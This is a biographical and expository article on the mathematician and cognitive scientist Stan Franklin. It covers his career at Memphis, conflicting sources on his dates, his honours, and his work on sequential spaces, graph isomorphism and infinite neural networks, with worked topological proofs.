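# The career of Stan Franklin, from topology to cognitive architectures

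## Franklin's posts, dates and honours

Stan Franklin (14 August 1931 – 23 January 2023) was an American mathematician who became a computer scientist and then a cognitive scientist. He spent most of his working life at the University of Memphis. Topology is the branch of mathematics that deals with closeness and continuity without measuring distance, and topologists know Franklin for his work on sequential spaces, in which convergent sequences are enough to determine which sets are closed. Researchers on machine consciousness know him for two pieces of software, IDA and LIDA. His group built IDA for the US Navy to assign sailors to new jobs. LIDA, its successor, adds learning, and Franklin intended it as a general model of mind.

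After Franklin's death, the philosopher David Chalmers predicted that he would have a central place in any history of artificial consciousness. Antonio Chella, who founded two journals on the subject, called him one of the field's founding fathers. Graesser, Kugele and Strain collected these tributes in *Academic World of Stan Franklin*.

A cognitive architecture is a theory of the fixed structures of a mind, stated precisely enough for programmers to build it as software. It specifies what kinds of memory the mind has, how it perceives and how it chooses its next action, but not what it knows. Global workspace theory is the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. Baars describes the mind as many specialised processes, most of them working unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for attention and is broadcast to all of these processes.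 IDA and LIDA are attempts to implement that broadcast on a computer.

### From Memphis State to UCLA and back

Franklin was a native of Memphis. At about 19 he was in the Marines, where he removed, repaired and installed aircraft radio receivers. Steve Strain, one of his last doctoral students, kept notes of their meetings. According to these notes, Franklin soldered so poorly that he had to stop, but he excelled at finding faults. He then earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics, with a minor in physics, at Memphis State (now the University of Memphis).

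Franklin began graduate work at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1959. The next year he published a short paper, "Eudoxus, Omar, and Continued Fractions", prompted by a book on Omar Khayyam that a visiting Iranian professor had given him. *The Mathematics Department, 1912-1973* (Stephens, 1973) dates his master's degree to 1962 and his doctorate to 1963. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Stanley Phillip Franklin* lists Robert Sorgenfrey as his adviser, and Academic Tree's *Stanley P. Franklin* gives his thesis title as "Concerning Continuous Relations".

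The nine years after Franklin's doctorate are the least well documented. The University of Memphis' *Arts & Sciences E-Files Newsletter* lists a National Science Foundation postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Washington, followed by teaching posts at Florida, Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh and the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur. A summary of Franklin's curriculum vitae by Art Graesser, the Memphis psychologist who worked with him for almost four decades, adds Tulane, UCLA, the Technion in Haifa and a mathematics centre in Amsterdam. These were probably short visits.

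Neither account dates the separate posts, but Graesser says Franklin spent seven years at Carnegie Mellon. That puts his arrival there at about 1965 and leaves roughly two years for Washington and Florida. His time in Kanpur must then have fallen within the Carnegie Mellon period. That fits the list of his doctoral students, three of whom took their degrees at the Indian Institute of Technology in 1970 and 1971.

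In June 1972 Franklin returned to Memphis State as professor and chair of mathematics, having lectured there as a visitor during the preceding academic year. He brought the journal *General Topology and Its Applications*, which he had managed since its first issue. He probably gave up the chair in 1983, although Graesser's summary gives 1984. Edward Ordman, whom Franklin hired in the spring or early summer of 1983, remembers finding another mathematician, Ralph Faudree, in the chairman's office when he arrived that August. Ordman had a practical reason to notice, since Faudree changed his teaching at the last minute.

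From the mid-1980s Franklin's interests moved to artificial intelligence. He co-founded the Institute for Intelligent Systems (IIS) at Memphis, published a survey of the field, *Artificial Minds*, in 1995, and founded the Cognitive Computing Research Group (CCRG), which built IDA and LIDA. In 1988, as an associate editor of *Mathematics of Control, Signals, and Systems*, he asked his colleague George Anastassiou to referee George Cybenko's proof that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, now a standard result in the field. In 2008 Franklin chaired the first Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, which met in Memphis.

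Franklin retired in December 2013 but kept working. Strain lists 31 papers from after his retirement, 30 published and one forthcoming. Nine date from 2014, so much of the work behind them must have been done before he retired. That does not explain the later papers, of which six date from 2015, three from 2016, four from 2018, six from 2020 and two from 2021. Nearly all have students or former students as co-authors. Franklin met Strain every week until September 2022, when he became too ill to continue. He died at home in Memphis four months later, aged 91, according to the University of Memphis announcement *Researcher and AI Pioneer Passes Away*.

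### The date of the first degree

Sources disagree on the year Franklin received his bachelor's degree. The University of Memphis newsletter gives 1949, both as his class year and in the sentence on the degree. Stephens gives 1959, as do Graesser and colleagues.

A 1949 graduation is very hard to believe, because Franklin was still 17 that summer. He would have had to finish college at that age, then enter the Marines, and then wait most of a decade before starting graduate school. If he graduated in 1959, he followed an ordinary path for a man of his generation, from military service to college and then to UCLA the same year.

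The better documents all date Franklin's degree to 1959. Stephens finished his history in August 1973, working from catalogues, office files and colleagues' memories. Franklin had asked him to write it and was his chairman at the time, so a ten-year error about Franklin's own degree would probably have been corrected. Franklin also approved a short biography for a science museum exhibit in Memphis, which gives the year as 1959. The University of Memphis keeps his curriculum vitae with the tributes. Strain believed that Franklin had written it himself after retiring, and Graesser's summary of it also gives 1959.

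The newsletter gives Franklin's college as "the then Memphis State College", which was its correct name in 1949, before the state legislature made it a university in July 1957. This doesn't confirm the graduation date, because a writer who started from the wrong year would have used the same name. The newsletter also gives his age at retirement as 81, when he was 82. The 1949 date may have come from confusion with the year he left high school, which would have been about then, or from a single wrong digit.

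There is a smaller conflict over the date of Franklin's doctorate. Strain remembers a UCLA doctoral diploma dated 1959 on Franklin's office wall. But Strain's own meeting notes record that Franklin only began at UCLA that year, and every other account dates the doctorate to 1963.

### Honours

The University of Memphis gave Franklin its Willard R. Sparks Eminent Faculty Award in 1997. The award is the university's highest faculty distinction and goes to one person a year for sustained contributions to scholarship, teaching and service. Under the present rules, a committee of nine professors picks three finalists, and three members of the university's Board of Visitors choose the winner, who receives $20,000. The university's *Willard R. Sparks Eminent Faculty Award Recipients*, which starts in 1993, lists Franklin as the fifth recipient and places him in Mathematical Sciences, although he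 had turned to artificial intelligence more than a decade earlier. Faudree had won in 1994, and Graesser won in 1999.

The W. Harry Feinstone Interdisciplinary Research Professorship is more like a job than a prize. Its holder is expected to do interdisciplinary research, serve as a model for other investigators and, as a secondary duty, promote such research across the campus. The role suited Franklin, who had spent years bringing psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists together, and Graesser called the appointment a crowning achievement.

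The year of that appointment is still uncertain. The University of Memphis' *Feinstone Interdisciplinary Research University Professorship Recipients* lists only the four holders named in 2025. Franklin had the title by 19 September 2008, when Arrabales (2008) used it in *Stan Franklin*, a profile that also placed him in the Department of Computer Science.

After retirement he became professor emeritus, and the University of Memphis' *Retired Faculty* lists him under that rank. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Stan Franklin* adds entries in *Who's Who in America* from 1982 and *Who's Who in the World* from 2000. Both are directories, so an entry is weak evidence of distinction. The substantial honours all came from his own university. His standing outside Memphis shows more in his journal editorships and in how often other researchers cited him.

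### Papers, citations and students

The University of Memphis newsletter credits Franklin with almost 300 published papers, 13,179 citations as of the morning it was written, and 25 doctoral students. The page is undated but was probably written in the late 2010s or soon after, since it describes the IIS as more than thirty years old and Franklin as still supervising two doctoral students.

Franklin's citations are very unevenly spread. Graesser reports about 4,600 in Google Scholar for "Is it an Agent, or just a Program?", a 1996 workshop paper in which he and Franklin defined an autonomous agent. That is roughly a third of the newsletter's total, though the share is approximate because the two counts come from different years. Graesser also gives Franklin an i10-index of 125, meaning that 125 of his papers had at least ten citations. More than half of his papers had fewer. This is not unusual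 for a long academic career, but it means that the total reflects the reach of one definition as much as the reception of IDA and LIDA.

On students the counts differ slightly. The Mathematics Genealogy Project has 23, against the newsletter's 25. The project relies on outsiders to send in additions and corrections, so it has probably missed a few. Its list is still useful for its dates:

| Place of degree | Students listed | Years |
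|---|---|---|
| Indian Institute of Technology | 3 | 1970–1971 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 4 | 1971–1973 |
| University of Memphis | 14 | 1984–2016 |
| University of Manchester | 1 | 2016 |
| No institution given | 1 | 2012 |

Javier Snaider is the one student listed without an institution. By his own account, he came from Argentina to Memphis to do his doctorate with Franklin. Nobody on the list finished between 1973 and 1984, almost exactly the years when Franklin was chair. Running the department may have left him little time to supervise students. The department had also only just won approval for a doctoral programme when he arrived, and would have needed some years to produce graduates. Eleven of the Memphis degrees with a known year date from 1996 or later, by which time Franklin was working on software agents and models of mind.

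### Where the record comes from

Much of what is known about Franklin's career beyond these dates comes from people who liked him. After his death, Graesser, Kugele and Strain gathered recollections from more than sixty colleagues, students and friends. Graesser had founded the IIS with him, and the other two had been his doctoral students. The university's pages are hardly more impartial, since it was celebrating a graduate who had come back and stayed for four decades.

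The contributors were often eyewitnesses, and for some episodes, such as the refereeing of Cybenko's paper, theirs may be the only account. Their recollections are good evidence of how Franklin taught, argued and ran a meeting, but much weaker evidence of whether his ideas were right. People mourning a friend do not usually list his failed projects, and the contributors mostly recall disagreements fondly. Max Louwerse, who joined the psychology department in 2000, recalled that he and Franklin often differed over what IDA and LIDA predicted, but did not say who was right. The models have to be judged on the published papers and on tests of the software.

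Recollections of Franklin also contain errors of date and fact. Anastassiou credited him with helping to establish mathematics at Memphis as a research department in the 1960s, when Franklin was still working elsewhere. Baars wrote that Franklin's Erdős number was 1, which would mean that he had published a paper with Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician with hundreds of collaborators. John Jackson, a British researcher who had put Franklin up on a visit to England, remembered Franklin telling him it was 2. Strain checked the publications and found that Jackson was right, because Franklin had written two papers with Yechezkel Zalcstein, who had written several with Erdős.

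## The mathematics of convergent sequences

Two years after his doctorate, Franklin (1965) asked in *Spaces in which sequences suffice* when the whole topology of a space can be recovered from knowing only which sequences of points converge, and to what.

A topological space is a set of points together with a family of subsets, called the open sets. The family must contain the empty set, the whole space, every union of its members and the intersection of any two. A set is closed if its complement is open. The closure of a set A is the smallest closed set that contains A, and a point x belongs to it exactly when every open set around x meets A. A sequence x₁, x₂, … converges to x if every open set around x contains all but finitely many terms of the sequence.

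In a metric space, where any two points have a distance, the convergent sequences determine the topology. If x lies in the closure of a set A, then for each n the ball of radius 1/n around x contains a point of A. Choosing one such point from each ball gives a sequence in A that converges to x. The convergent sequences therefore determine the closure of every set, and the closures determine the closed and open sets. The argument uses only a countable list of ever smaller neighbourhoods of x, so it also works in any first-countable space, meaning one where every point has such a list.

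Without a countable neighborhood base at each point, convergent sequences may not determine the topology. In the cocountable topology on an uncountable set, such as the real numbers, a set is open if it is empty or omits only countably many points. If a sequence converges to x, removing every term that differs from x removes only countably many points, so the remaining set is open and contains x. The sequence must eventually stay in this set, where its terms can only equal x. The convergent sequences are therefore the ones that are eventually constant, exactly as in the discrete topology, where every set is open. The two topologies still differ, because single points are open only in the discrete one.

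Even a space as ordinary as ℓ¹, the space of absolutely summable sequences of real numbers, has two different topologies with the same convergent sequences. One of them comes from a complete metric. Siwiec (1975) cites this example, due to Conway, in *Generalizations of the First Axiom of Countability*.

One remedy is to replace sequences with nets or filters, which are more general and describe the topology of any space. The other, according to Goreham's *Sequential Convergence in Topological Spaces*, is to keep sequences and find out where they work, which is what Franklin did. He was not quite the first. Maurice Fréchet had made convergent sequences his starting point in 1906, and Moore and Mrówka had named "spaces determined by sequences" in a 1964 abstract. Siwiec lists these as the same spaces that Franklin studied. Franklin's main addition was a theorem that describes the spaces without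 mentioning sequences.

### Sequential spaces as quotients

A set U is sequentially open if every sequence that converges to a point of U eventually stays in U. A set is sequentially closed if it contains all limits of convergent sequences of its points. A set is sequentially open exactly when its complement is sequentially closed.

Every open set is sequentially open, by the definition of convergence. A space is sequential if every sequentially open set is also open or, equivalently, if every sequentially closed set is closed. All first-countable spaces are sequential. An uncountable set with the cocountable topology is not, because every subset is sequentially open but some subsets are not open. A function on a sequential space is continuous if and only if it preserves the limits of sequences, a test familiar from calculus.

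Franklin proved that the sequential spaces are exactly the quotients of metric spaces. A quotient is made by gluing points of a space together, as gluing the two ends of an interval makes a circle. Given a map f from a space X onto a set Y, points of X with the same image become one point of Y. A subset V of Y is open in the quotient exactly when its preimage, the set of points that f sends into V, is open in X.

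One half of the proof is short. Let Y be a quotient of a metric space X, with quotient map f, and let U be a sequentially open subset of Y. If a sequence in X converges to a point in the preimage of U, its image converges to a point in U because f is continuous. The image sequence is therefore eventually in U, so the original sequence is eventually in the preimage. This shows that the preimage is sequentially open, and therefore open, since X is a metric space. By the definition of a quotient, U is open too.

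For the other half, Y is any sequential space, and the task is to find a metric space that yields Y when glued. The raw material is the convergent sequences of Y:

1. For every convergent sequence x₁, x₂, … in Y and every limit x of it, take a separate copy of the set {0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, …}, with its usual distances.
2. Put all the copies side by side, and let any two points from different copies be at distance 1. This disjoint sum is a metric space X, usually an enormous one.
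3. In each copy, send the point 1/i to xᵢ and the point 0 to x. Every point of Y is the image of something, because constant sequences converge.

This map is continuous. If V is open in Y, any sequence that converges to a point of V eventually stays in V, so the preimage of V is open in every copy.

The last step is to check that the gluing produces no extra open sets. Suppose the preimage of V is open in X, and take any sequence (xᵢ) in Y that converges to a point x of V. In the corresponding copy, the preimage contains 0, and because it is open, it also contains 1/i for all large i. So xᵢ lies in V for all large i. V is therefore sequentially open, and since Y is sequential, V is open.

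Only the last sentence uses the assumption about Y. For any other space, the same construction gives a topology with more open sets, namely all the sequentially open ones. For example, it turns the cocountable topology into the discrete topology.

Goreham calls the theorem "quite remarkable", partly because quotients of metric spaces are easy to make. Topologists can therefore tell that many of the spaces they build by gluing are sequential without examining their sequences. The theorem also completed a series of similar results. Around 1960 Ponomarev and Hanai had independently characterised the first-countable spaces as the images of metric spaces under open maps, which send open sets to open sets. Alexander Arhangel'skii then found a similar description of the Fréchet–Urysohn spaces, a wider class, and Franklin's theorem covers the sequential spaces, the widest of the three.

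### A point that takes two steps to reach

An example from the 1965 paper separates Franklin's class from Arhangel'skii's. It starts with two separate spaces, the real line with 0 removed and the set {0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, …}, and glues each point 1/i of the set to the point 1/i on the line. The result has the same points as the real line, but 0 is attached only through the points 1/i.

Away from 0, the open sets are the usual ones. An open set around 0 must contain 1/i for all large i and a small interval around each of these points. The intervals may shrink arbitrarily fast, and the set need not contain any negative numbers. The space is sequential because it is a quotient of a metric space.

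Let A be the set of all points except 0 and the points 1/i. Any open set around 0 contains an interval around some 1/i, and that interval contains points of A. So 0 is in the closure of A.

No sequence in A converges to 0, however. Suppose one did. It would also converge to 0 in the ordinary sense, because ordinary intervals around 0 are still open here. Only finitely many of its terms could then lie near any given 1/i, and none of them equals 1/i, so some interval around 1/i contains no terms at all. Choose such an interval for every i. Together with the point 0, these intervals form an open set around 0 that the sequence never enters, which is a contradiction. (Goreham sets the width of the interval at 1/i from the ith term alone, which would let other terms in, but his conclusion is correct.)

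Taking limits twice does reach 0. Each 1/i is the limit of a sequence in A, so the first round of limits adds all the points 1/i. These points converge to 0, so the second round adds 0.

Franklin and Arhangel'skii (1968) used this count to measure spaces in *Ordinal invariants for topological spaces*. Starting with a set, each round adds the limits of all convergent sequences in the set obtained so far. If no finite number of rounds is enough, the process combines everything obtained so far and continues, numbering the later rounds with infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The sequential order of a space is the smallest number of rounds that is enough for every subset. The ordinary real line has order 1, and Franklin's altered line has order 2.

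The process always stops by the first uncountable ordinal. A sequence has only countably many terms, so if each term was added at a countable stage, all of them are present by some countable stage, and the limit is added by the next one.

Franklin and J. R. Boone later asked whether every sequential space of order 2 must contain a copy of one standard example, S₂, which consists of a sequence with its limit, where each term is itself the limit of its own sequence of isolated points. Rajagopalan (1976), in *Sequential order and spaces $S_{n}$*, showed that the answer is no in general but yes for countable spaces. Dolecki and Nogura (2000) were still studying how sequential order behaves when spaces are multiplied together in *Sequential Order of Finite Products of Topologies*.

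In a Fréchet–Urysohn space, adding the limits of sequences in a set A to A once gives its whole closure, so every point in the closure is the limit of a sequence in A. A sequential space guarantees only that if A is not closed, at least one point outside A is the limit of a sequence in A. Franklin's altered line is sequential, but it is not Fréchet–Urysohn because it contains a set A whose closure includes 0, although no sequence in A converges to 0.

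### Where the property breaks down

Gluing preserves the property of being sequential, but two other common operations may not. One is taking a subspace, which means keeping some of a space's points with the topology they inherit. For example, the subspace of Franklin's altered line consisting of 0 and the points of A is not sequential. The only sequences in it that converge to 0 are those that eventually stay there, so the set {0} is sequentially open. But {0} is not open, because every open set around 0 meets A.

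Franklin (1967), in *Spaces in which sequences suffice II*, proved that if every subspace of a sequential space is sequential, the space is Fréchet–Urysohn. If a space is not Fréchet–Urysohn, some set in it has a point in its closure that no sequence in the set converges to, and the subspace formed by adding that point to the set is not sequential. Closed subspaces of a sequential space, however, are always sequential.

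A product of sequential spaces can also fail to be sequential, and Franklin published an elegant argument for this by T. K. Boehme. The argument needs a space in which no sequence has two limits but which is not Hausdorff, meaning that some two points cannot be separated by disjoint open sets. Franklin's 1967 paper describes such a space, which consists of an infinite grid of isolated points, arranged in columns, and two more points, p and q. An open set around p must contain all but finitely many whole columns, and an open set around q must contain all but finitely many points of each column.

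Any two such sets overlap, so p and q cannot be separated, but no sequence converges to both. A sequence of grid points that converges to p has only finitely many terms in each column, and removing those terms from the grid leaves an open set around q that contains none of the sequence's terms.

Now form the product of this space with itself, whose points are pairs, and consider the diagonal, the set of pairs (x, x). Because limits are unique, a sequence on the diagonal can converge only to another point of the diagonal, which is therefore sequentially closed. But the pair (p, q) lies in its closure, so it is not closed. The product is not sequential, even though the original space is Fréchet–Urysohn and compact. (A space is compact if any collection of open sets that covers it has a finite subcollection that also covers it.)

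### Moore, Mrówka and Čech

In the same 1964 abstract, Moore and Mrówka had introduced a weaker property, now called countable tightness. A space has it if every point in the closure of any set lies in the closure of some countable subset of that set. Every sequential space has countable tightness, but the converse is false, since the subspace made of A and 0 has countable tightness and is not sequential.

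Franklin (1969), in *On two questions of Moore and Mrowka*, went further by constructing a countably tight space whose only convergent sequences are those that eventually stay constant. Goreham describes the construction, which starts from βN, a compact Hausdorff space that contains the natural numbers N as a dense subset and already has no non-trivial convergent sequences. Franklin enlarged the family of open sets so that every set containing N became open. Adding open sets cannot make more sequences converge. Every set disjoint from N is now closed, so any new points in the closure of a set must come from its part inside N. That part is countable, so the space is countably tight.

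The enlarged topology is no longer compact, and the compact case proved far harder. The question of whether every compact Hausdorff space of countable tightness is sequential became known as the Moore–Mrówka problem. However, in *Compact C-spaces and S-spaces*, Rajagopalan (1977) attributes only the question for general Hausdorff spaces to Moore and Mrówka, and credits the compact version to others, including Arhangel'skii.

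The usual axioms of set theory, ZFC, do not settle the problem. In the mid-1970s Ostaszewski and Fedorchuk built counterexamples using an additional axiom called diamond. Balogh (1989) proved in *On compact Hausdorff spaces of countable tightness* that the answer is yes under a different axiom, the Proper Forcing Axiom.

Diamond implies the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the natural numbers but smaller than the real line. It was still unclear whether the continuum hypothesis alone was enough to give a counterexample. Rajagopalan announced that it was, but put off the proof because it was too long for his lecture. Dow and Eisworth (2014) proved him wrong in *CH and the Moore-Mrowka Problem* by showing that the continuum hypothesis is consistent with a positive answer.

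Franklin's best-documented collaboration in these years was with Rajagopalan. In *Some examples in topology* (1971), they solved one old problem of the Czech topologist Eduard Čech and partly solved another. The paper's examples, most of them related to sequential spaces, include compactifications of the integers (compact spaces that contain the integers as a dense subset) and spaces built from many sequences with a common limit. One example had previously been known only under the continuum hypothesis, and another disproved a published claim. Rajagopalan later used one of the spaces to answer part of a question Zbigniew Semadeni had asked in 1959.

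The two men also studied subsequential spaces, which are the subspaces of sequential spaces. They asked whether every compact Hausdorff subsequential space must be sequential, and Nyikos still listed the question as unsolved in *Sequential Extensions of Countably Compact Spaces*. The answer is yes under the Proper Forcing Axiom, by Balogh's theorem. It is also yes under the continuum hypothesis, which follows from combining a result in Nyikos's paper with an earlier theorem of Ismail and Nyikos. Any counterexample would therefore require a model of set theory in which both axioms fail.

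### The journal

Franklin helped start the journal *Topology and its Applications*, which he managed from its first issue. It began as *General Topology and Its Applications* and took its present name in 1980. Graesser credited Franklin with founding the journal, but this is probably too simple, because his role as manager does not show that the idea was his or that he acted alone.

Franklin edited the proceedings of a 1968 topology conference in Kanpur with Zdeněk Frolík and Václav Koutník. The volume appeared in Prague in 1971 and included Paul Meyer's *New cardinal invariants for topological spaces*.

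### Sequential spaces in recent research

Mathematicians still use the concept, often as a standard tool that needs no introduction. In probability theory, *Càdlàguity and compactness in submetric spaces* (2026) deals with spaces whose topology is at least as fine as some metric topology but need not come from a metric itself. Its applications include random paths that can jump. For such paths, it is often easier to say which sequences should converge than to describe the open sets. Taking the sequentially closed sets as the closed sets then gives a topology, which can have many more open sets than the one the convergent sequences came from.

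Another 2026 paper, *Applications of sequential spaces to Smyth power spaces and sober spaces*, concerns a construction from theoretical computer science. The points of a Smyth power space are certain compact subsets of another space, and they can represent the possible results of a program whose outcome is not fixed. The paper includes a first-countable, and therefore sequential, space whose Smyth power space is not sequential. Like taking subspaces or products, then, forming the Smyth power space does not always preserve sequentiality.

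*The Shape of Generating Families* (2025) is closer to Franklin's original question. It compares how complicated a family of convergent sequences, or of compact sets, has to be to determine a topology. The quotient theorem itself appears as mathematical background in an appendix to *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (2026), a study of neural networks that take graphs as input.

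## Building a research department and an AI institute at Memphis

Several mathematicians at Memphis State were surprised when a well-known topologist from Carnegie Mellon appeared among the candidates to lead their department. John Haddock, who had joined it in 1970, explained the puzzle in the tributes that Graesser and colleagues collected. Franklin had family in Memphis, and Elna McBride, who had taught him as an undergraduate, sat on the search committee. (Haddock remembered her as its head, but Stephens, another member, gives that role to an associate dean, Victor Feisal.)

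According to the University of Memphis newsletter, Franklin's task was to turn a teaching department into one that also did research and could award doctorates. Others had already begun this work. By 1972 the department had 34 members, 21 of them with doctorates in mathematics. The University of Memphis' *Research* describes the group hired in 1970 and 1971, which included Haddock, Ralph Faudree, Cecil Rousseau and Richard Schelp, as perhaps the first on campus whose job included research.

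Franklin did not start the doctoral programme either. Stephens records that the state's higher education commission approved it on 19 May 1972, a few weeks before Franklin took over. The university's research page dates the approval to 1969, but Stephens was writing only a year after the event and gives the exact day. The new degree, however, was in the college teaching of mathematics, and the researchers still had full teaching loads.

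### Time and money for research

Almost as soon as he arrived, Franklin cut the teaching load of the department's researchers from four courses a semester to two. Haddock thought at most two other departments on campus did the same. Administrators and other chairs objected strongly, but Franklin kept the policy and expected a good deal of research in return.

The change was expensive because the department had 4,589 enrolments in the autumn of 1971. The department probably kept costs down partly by having graduate students teach. For 1973–74 it gave up one faculty position to pay for five graduate assistants, bringing their number to 25.

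Franklin also brought in topologists. M. Rajagopalan, his collaborator on sequential spaces, came in 1972. Barbara Thomas, who had earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon that year, followed in January 1973. The department's visiting speakers became more eminent too. In 1971–72 most came from universities in the region, but the next year they included Paul Halmos, Walter Rudin, Per Enflo and László Lovász.

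Franklin's best-known investment was outside his own field, in the work of Faudree, Rousseau and Schelp on Ramsey theory, the study of how large a structure must be before some pattern in it becomes unavoidable. Any group of six people, for example, includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. A paper by the three men caught Paul Erdős's attention, and Franklin had to haggle with Jerry Boone, the vice president for academic affairs, for the money to bring Erdős to Memphis.

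Erdős first came to Memphis in 1974. He returned two or three times a year and held an adjunct post for almost two decades. Faudree, Schelp and Rousseau together wrote 50 papers with him, by Steve Strain's count. Faudree must have worked on nearly all of them, since the University of Memphis credits him with more than 45 and The Daily Helmsman's *Nation loses great mathematician* (2015) with nearly 50. Franklin, whose Erdős number is 2, never wrote a paper with Erdős.

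These collaborations gave the department an international reputation in combinatorics and later helped it recruit Béla Bollobás, a leading figure in the field. Alistair Windsor, who contributed notes on the department to the tributes, wrote that they raised it to the highest tier, which is generous. Three men hired before Franklin did the mathematics that attracted Erdős. Franklin gave them time for more research and found the money for the visits.

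### The computer literacy laboratory

In the early 1980s Franklin turned to teaching non-mathematicians, a project he described in the PC Magazine article "A Lab for All Seasons" (1982). College computing courses at the time mostly trained programmers or covered the role of computers in society, and Memphis State had no course that gave beginners practice on a computer.

A faculty committee consulted Charles Brandon, one of the first employees of Federal Express and in effect its first chief technology officer. Brandon proposed a broad course on hardware, applications, and the effects of computers on organisations and society, and agreed to join the faculty for a year. He and Frank Watson, an attorney, raised $135,000 to equip the laboratory and run the course at first. Most of the money came from Federal Express, which hoped to have its employees trained there.

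The hardest decision was which 20 computers to buy. Four committee members owned the Radio Shack Model II, which had plenty of software and reliable local service. The IBM PC was new, with little software and untested servicing. The committee still preferred it because it was a 16-bit machine at the start of its life, while the Model II was an 8-bit machine at its peak. IBM could not promise delivery in time, and the committee nearly had to settle for the Model II, but a shop in Little Rock had the PCs. The choice turned out well, as the IBM PC soon became the industry standard.

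The course began in the spring of 1982 and was open to the public. Students built simple circuits from logic gates in their first session, then learned to program and to use word processors, spreadsheets and databases. One student wrote a program to calculate the weight and placement of cargo and fuel in aircraft. The three-hour sessions proved too long, so the staff split them in two.

Franklin judged the course a success from a questionnaire on the last day, which showed enthusiasm but did not measure learning. The University of Memphis newsletter calls the programme one of the first in the world to teach computer literacy, which is plausible. Windsor wrote that it was the first in the country by one measure, but did not name the measure. An article printed alongside Franklin's describes computer camps that Duke University had been running since summer 1981 and two teaching laboratories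 it opened in 1982, each with at least 40 IBM PCs.

### From a degree to a department

A bachelor's degree in mathematics with a concentration in computer science began in 1982, according to the University of Memphis' *Department at a Glance*, the computer science department's own history. A separate division followed in 1999, and the state board had approved a full department by 2005. The university's newsletter wrongly states that computer science split off from mathematics in 1982, with Franklin as chairman of the new department, but Franklin's article, published in December 1982, identifies him as chairman of Mathematical Sciences.

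Computing had been growing inside mathematics for more than a decade by then. James Jamison began promoting courses in numerical analysis in 1971, and by 1972 graduate students could take a master's degree with a major in computer science. Most of the specialists were hired after Franklin's time as chair, from 1984, when Faudree held the post. The division's first director was Max Garzon, who had already written a series of papers with Franklin on what neural networks can compute.

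### Finite spaces and graph isomorphism

Franklin's own move into computing started from topology. Two graphs, or networks of points joined by edges, are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of their points. At the time, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic, that is, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graphs' size. A problem is isomorphism complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for graph isomorphism, and vice versa.

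In *Testing homotopy equivalence is isomorphism complete* (1986), Zalcstein and Franklin proved that deciding whether two finite topological spaces are homotopy equivalent is one such problem. Homotopy equivalence is looser than having the same topology. It requires continuous maps in both directions such that each round trip can be continuously deformed into the map that leaves every point in place. For example, a disc is homotopy equivalent to a single point, but a circle is not.

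One argument for the result uses a theorem that Robert Stong had published in 1966. Some points of a finite space can be slid continuously onto another point and removed, leaving a homotopy equivalent space. Removing them one at a time leaves a core, and two finite spaces are homotopy equivalent exactly when their cores have the same topology. Finding the cores is quick. Every point in a finite space has a smallest open set around it, and recording which points lie in which of these sets turns the comparison of two cores into a graph isomorphism problem.

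In the other direction, any graph gives a finite space with one point for each vertex and one for each edge. The smallest open set around an edge contains the edge and its two end vertices, while each vertex is open on its own. If every vertex has at least two edges, the space has no removable points, so two such spaces are homotopy equivalent only if the graphs are isomorphic. Adding two new vertices joined to each other and to everything else gives every vertex at least two edges without affecting whether two graphs are isomorphic.

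The result showed that this question in topology and a famous question about graphs are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. Garzon was working on similar questions, and *Complexity of Isomorphism Testing* (Garzon and Zalcstein, 1986) presented what seemed to be the first isomorphism-complete problems in group theory.

### Neural networks with infinitely many cells

In *Global Dynamics in Neural Networks* (1989), Franklin and Garzon asked which transformations a neural network can carry out in a single step. Their network has infinitely many cells, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with finitely many incoming and outgoing links. All cells update at once, and their values come from a finite ring, which is a finite set with addition and multiplication, such as the hours on a clock.

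Each cell i adds up its weighted inputs:

netᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ fⱼ(netⱼ(t))

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight on the link from cell j to cell i, and fⱼ is the activation function of cell j, which turns the cell's input into its output. Franklin and Garzon required that fⱼ(0) = 0, so that a cell with zero input has zero output, and that fⱼ(1) have a multiplicative inverse.

One step of the network changes the whole pattern of inputs x into a new pattern T(x). Write eʲ for the pattern with 1 at cell j and 0 elsewhere. The theorem is that some network with the given activation functions carries out T if and only if:

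1. T(0) = 0.
2. T is continuous.
3. Each T(eʲ) is non-zero at only finitely many cells.
4. T(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ [fⱼ(xⱼ) / fⱼ(1)] T(eʲ)ᵢ for every pattern x and cell i.

The fourth condition means that the response to any pattern is a sum of the responses to single active cells, each scaled by that cell's activation function. Continuity is defined using a topology in which a basic open set fixes the values at finitely many cells and leaves the rest free. With this topology, the space of patterns is a copy of the Cantor set, a standard object in Franklin's old field.

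Checking that every network meets the four conditions is fairly easy. Reconstructing a network from T is harder and relies on a convergent sequence. The patterns e¹, e², … converge to 0 because any given cell is active in only one of them. Since T is continuous, T(e¹), T(e²), … also converge to 0, so for a given cell i, T(eʲ)ᵢ is non-zero for only finitely many j. The reconstructed network has a link from each such cell j to i, with weight T(eʲ)ᵢ / fⱼ(1). Each cell therefore has finitely many incoming links, the third condition limits the outgoing ones, and the fourth ensures that the network computes T.

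This theorem alone does not show that such networks can do everything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. Garzon and Franklin (1989) filled this gap in *Neural computability II* by proving that their networks are at least as powerful as cellular automata, which are grids of identical cells following the same local rule. A cellular automaton can imitate a Turing machine if each cell stores the contents of one square of the tape and the cell for the square being read also stores the machine's internal state. Only that cell and its neighbors need to change at each step.

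The network needs an infinite supply of cells because n cells with r possible values each have only rⁿ states, so without new input a finite network must eventually repeat itself. The extra cells serve as the tape, and assuming an infinite supply of them is no worse than Turing's assumption of an unlimited tape. But unlike a Turing machine, which has a finite list of rules, an infinite network may have infinitely many unrelated weights. Those weights could store the answers to a problem that no Turing machine can solve. Garzon (1990) therefore described computation on infinite networks as a proper generalisation of Turing's in *Cellular automata and discrete neural networks*.

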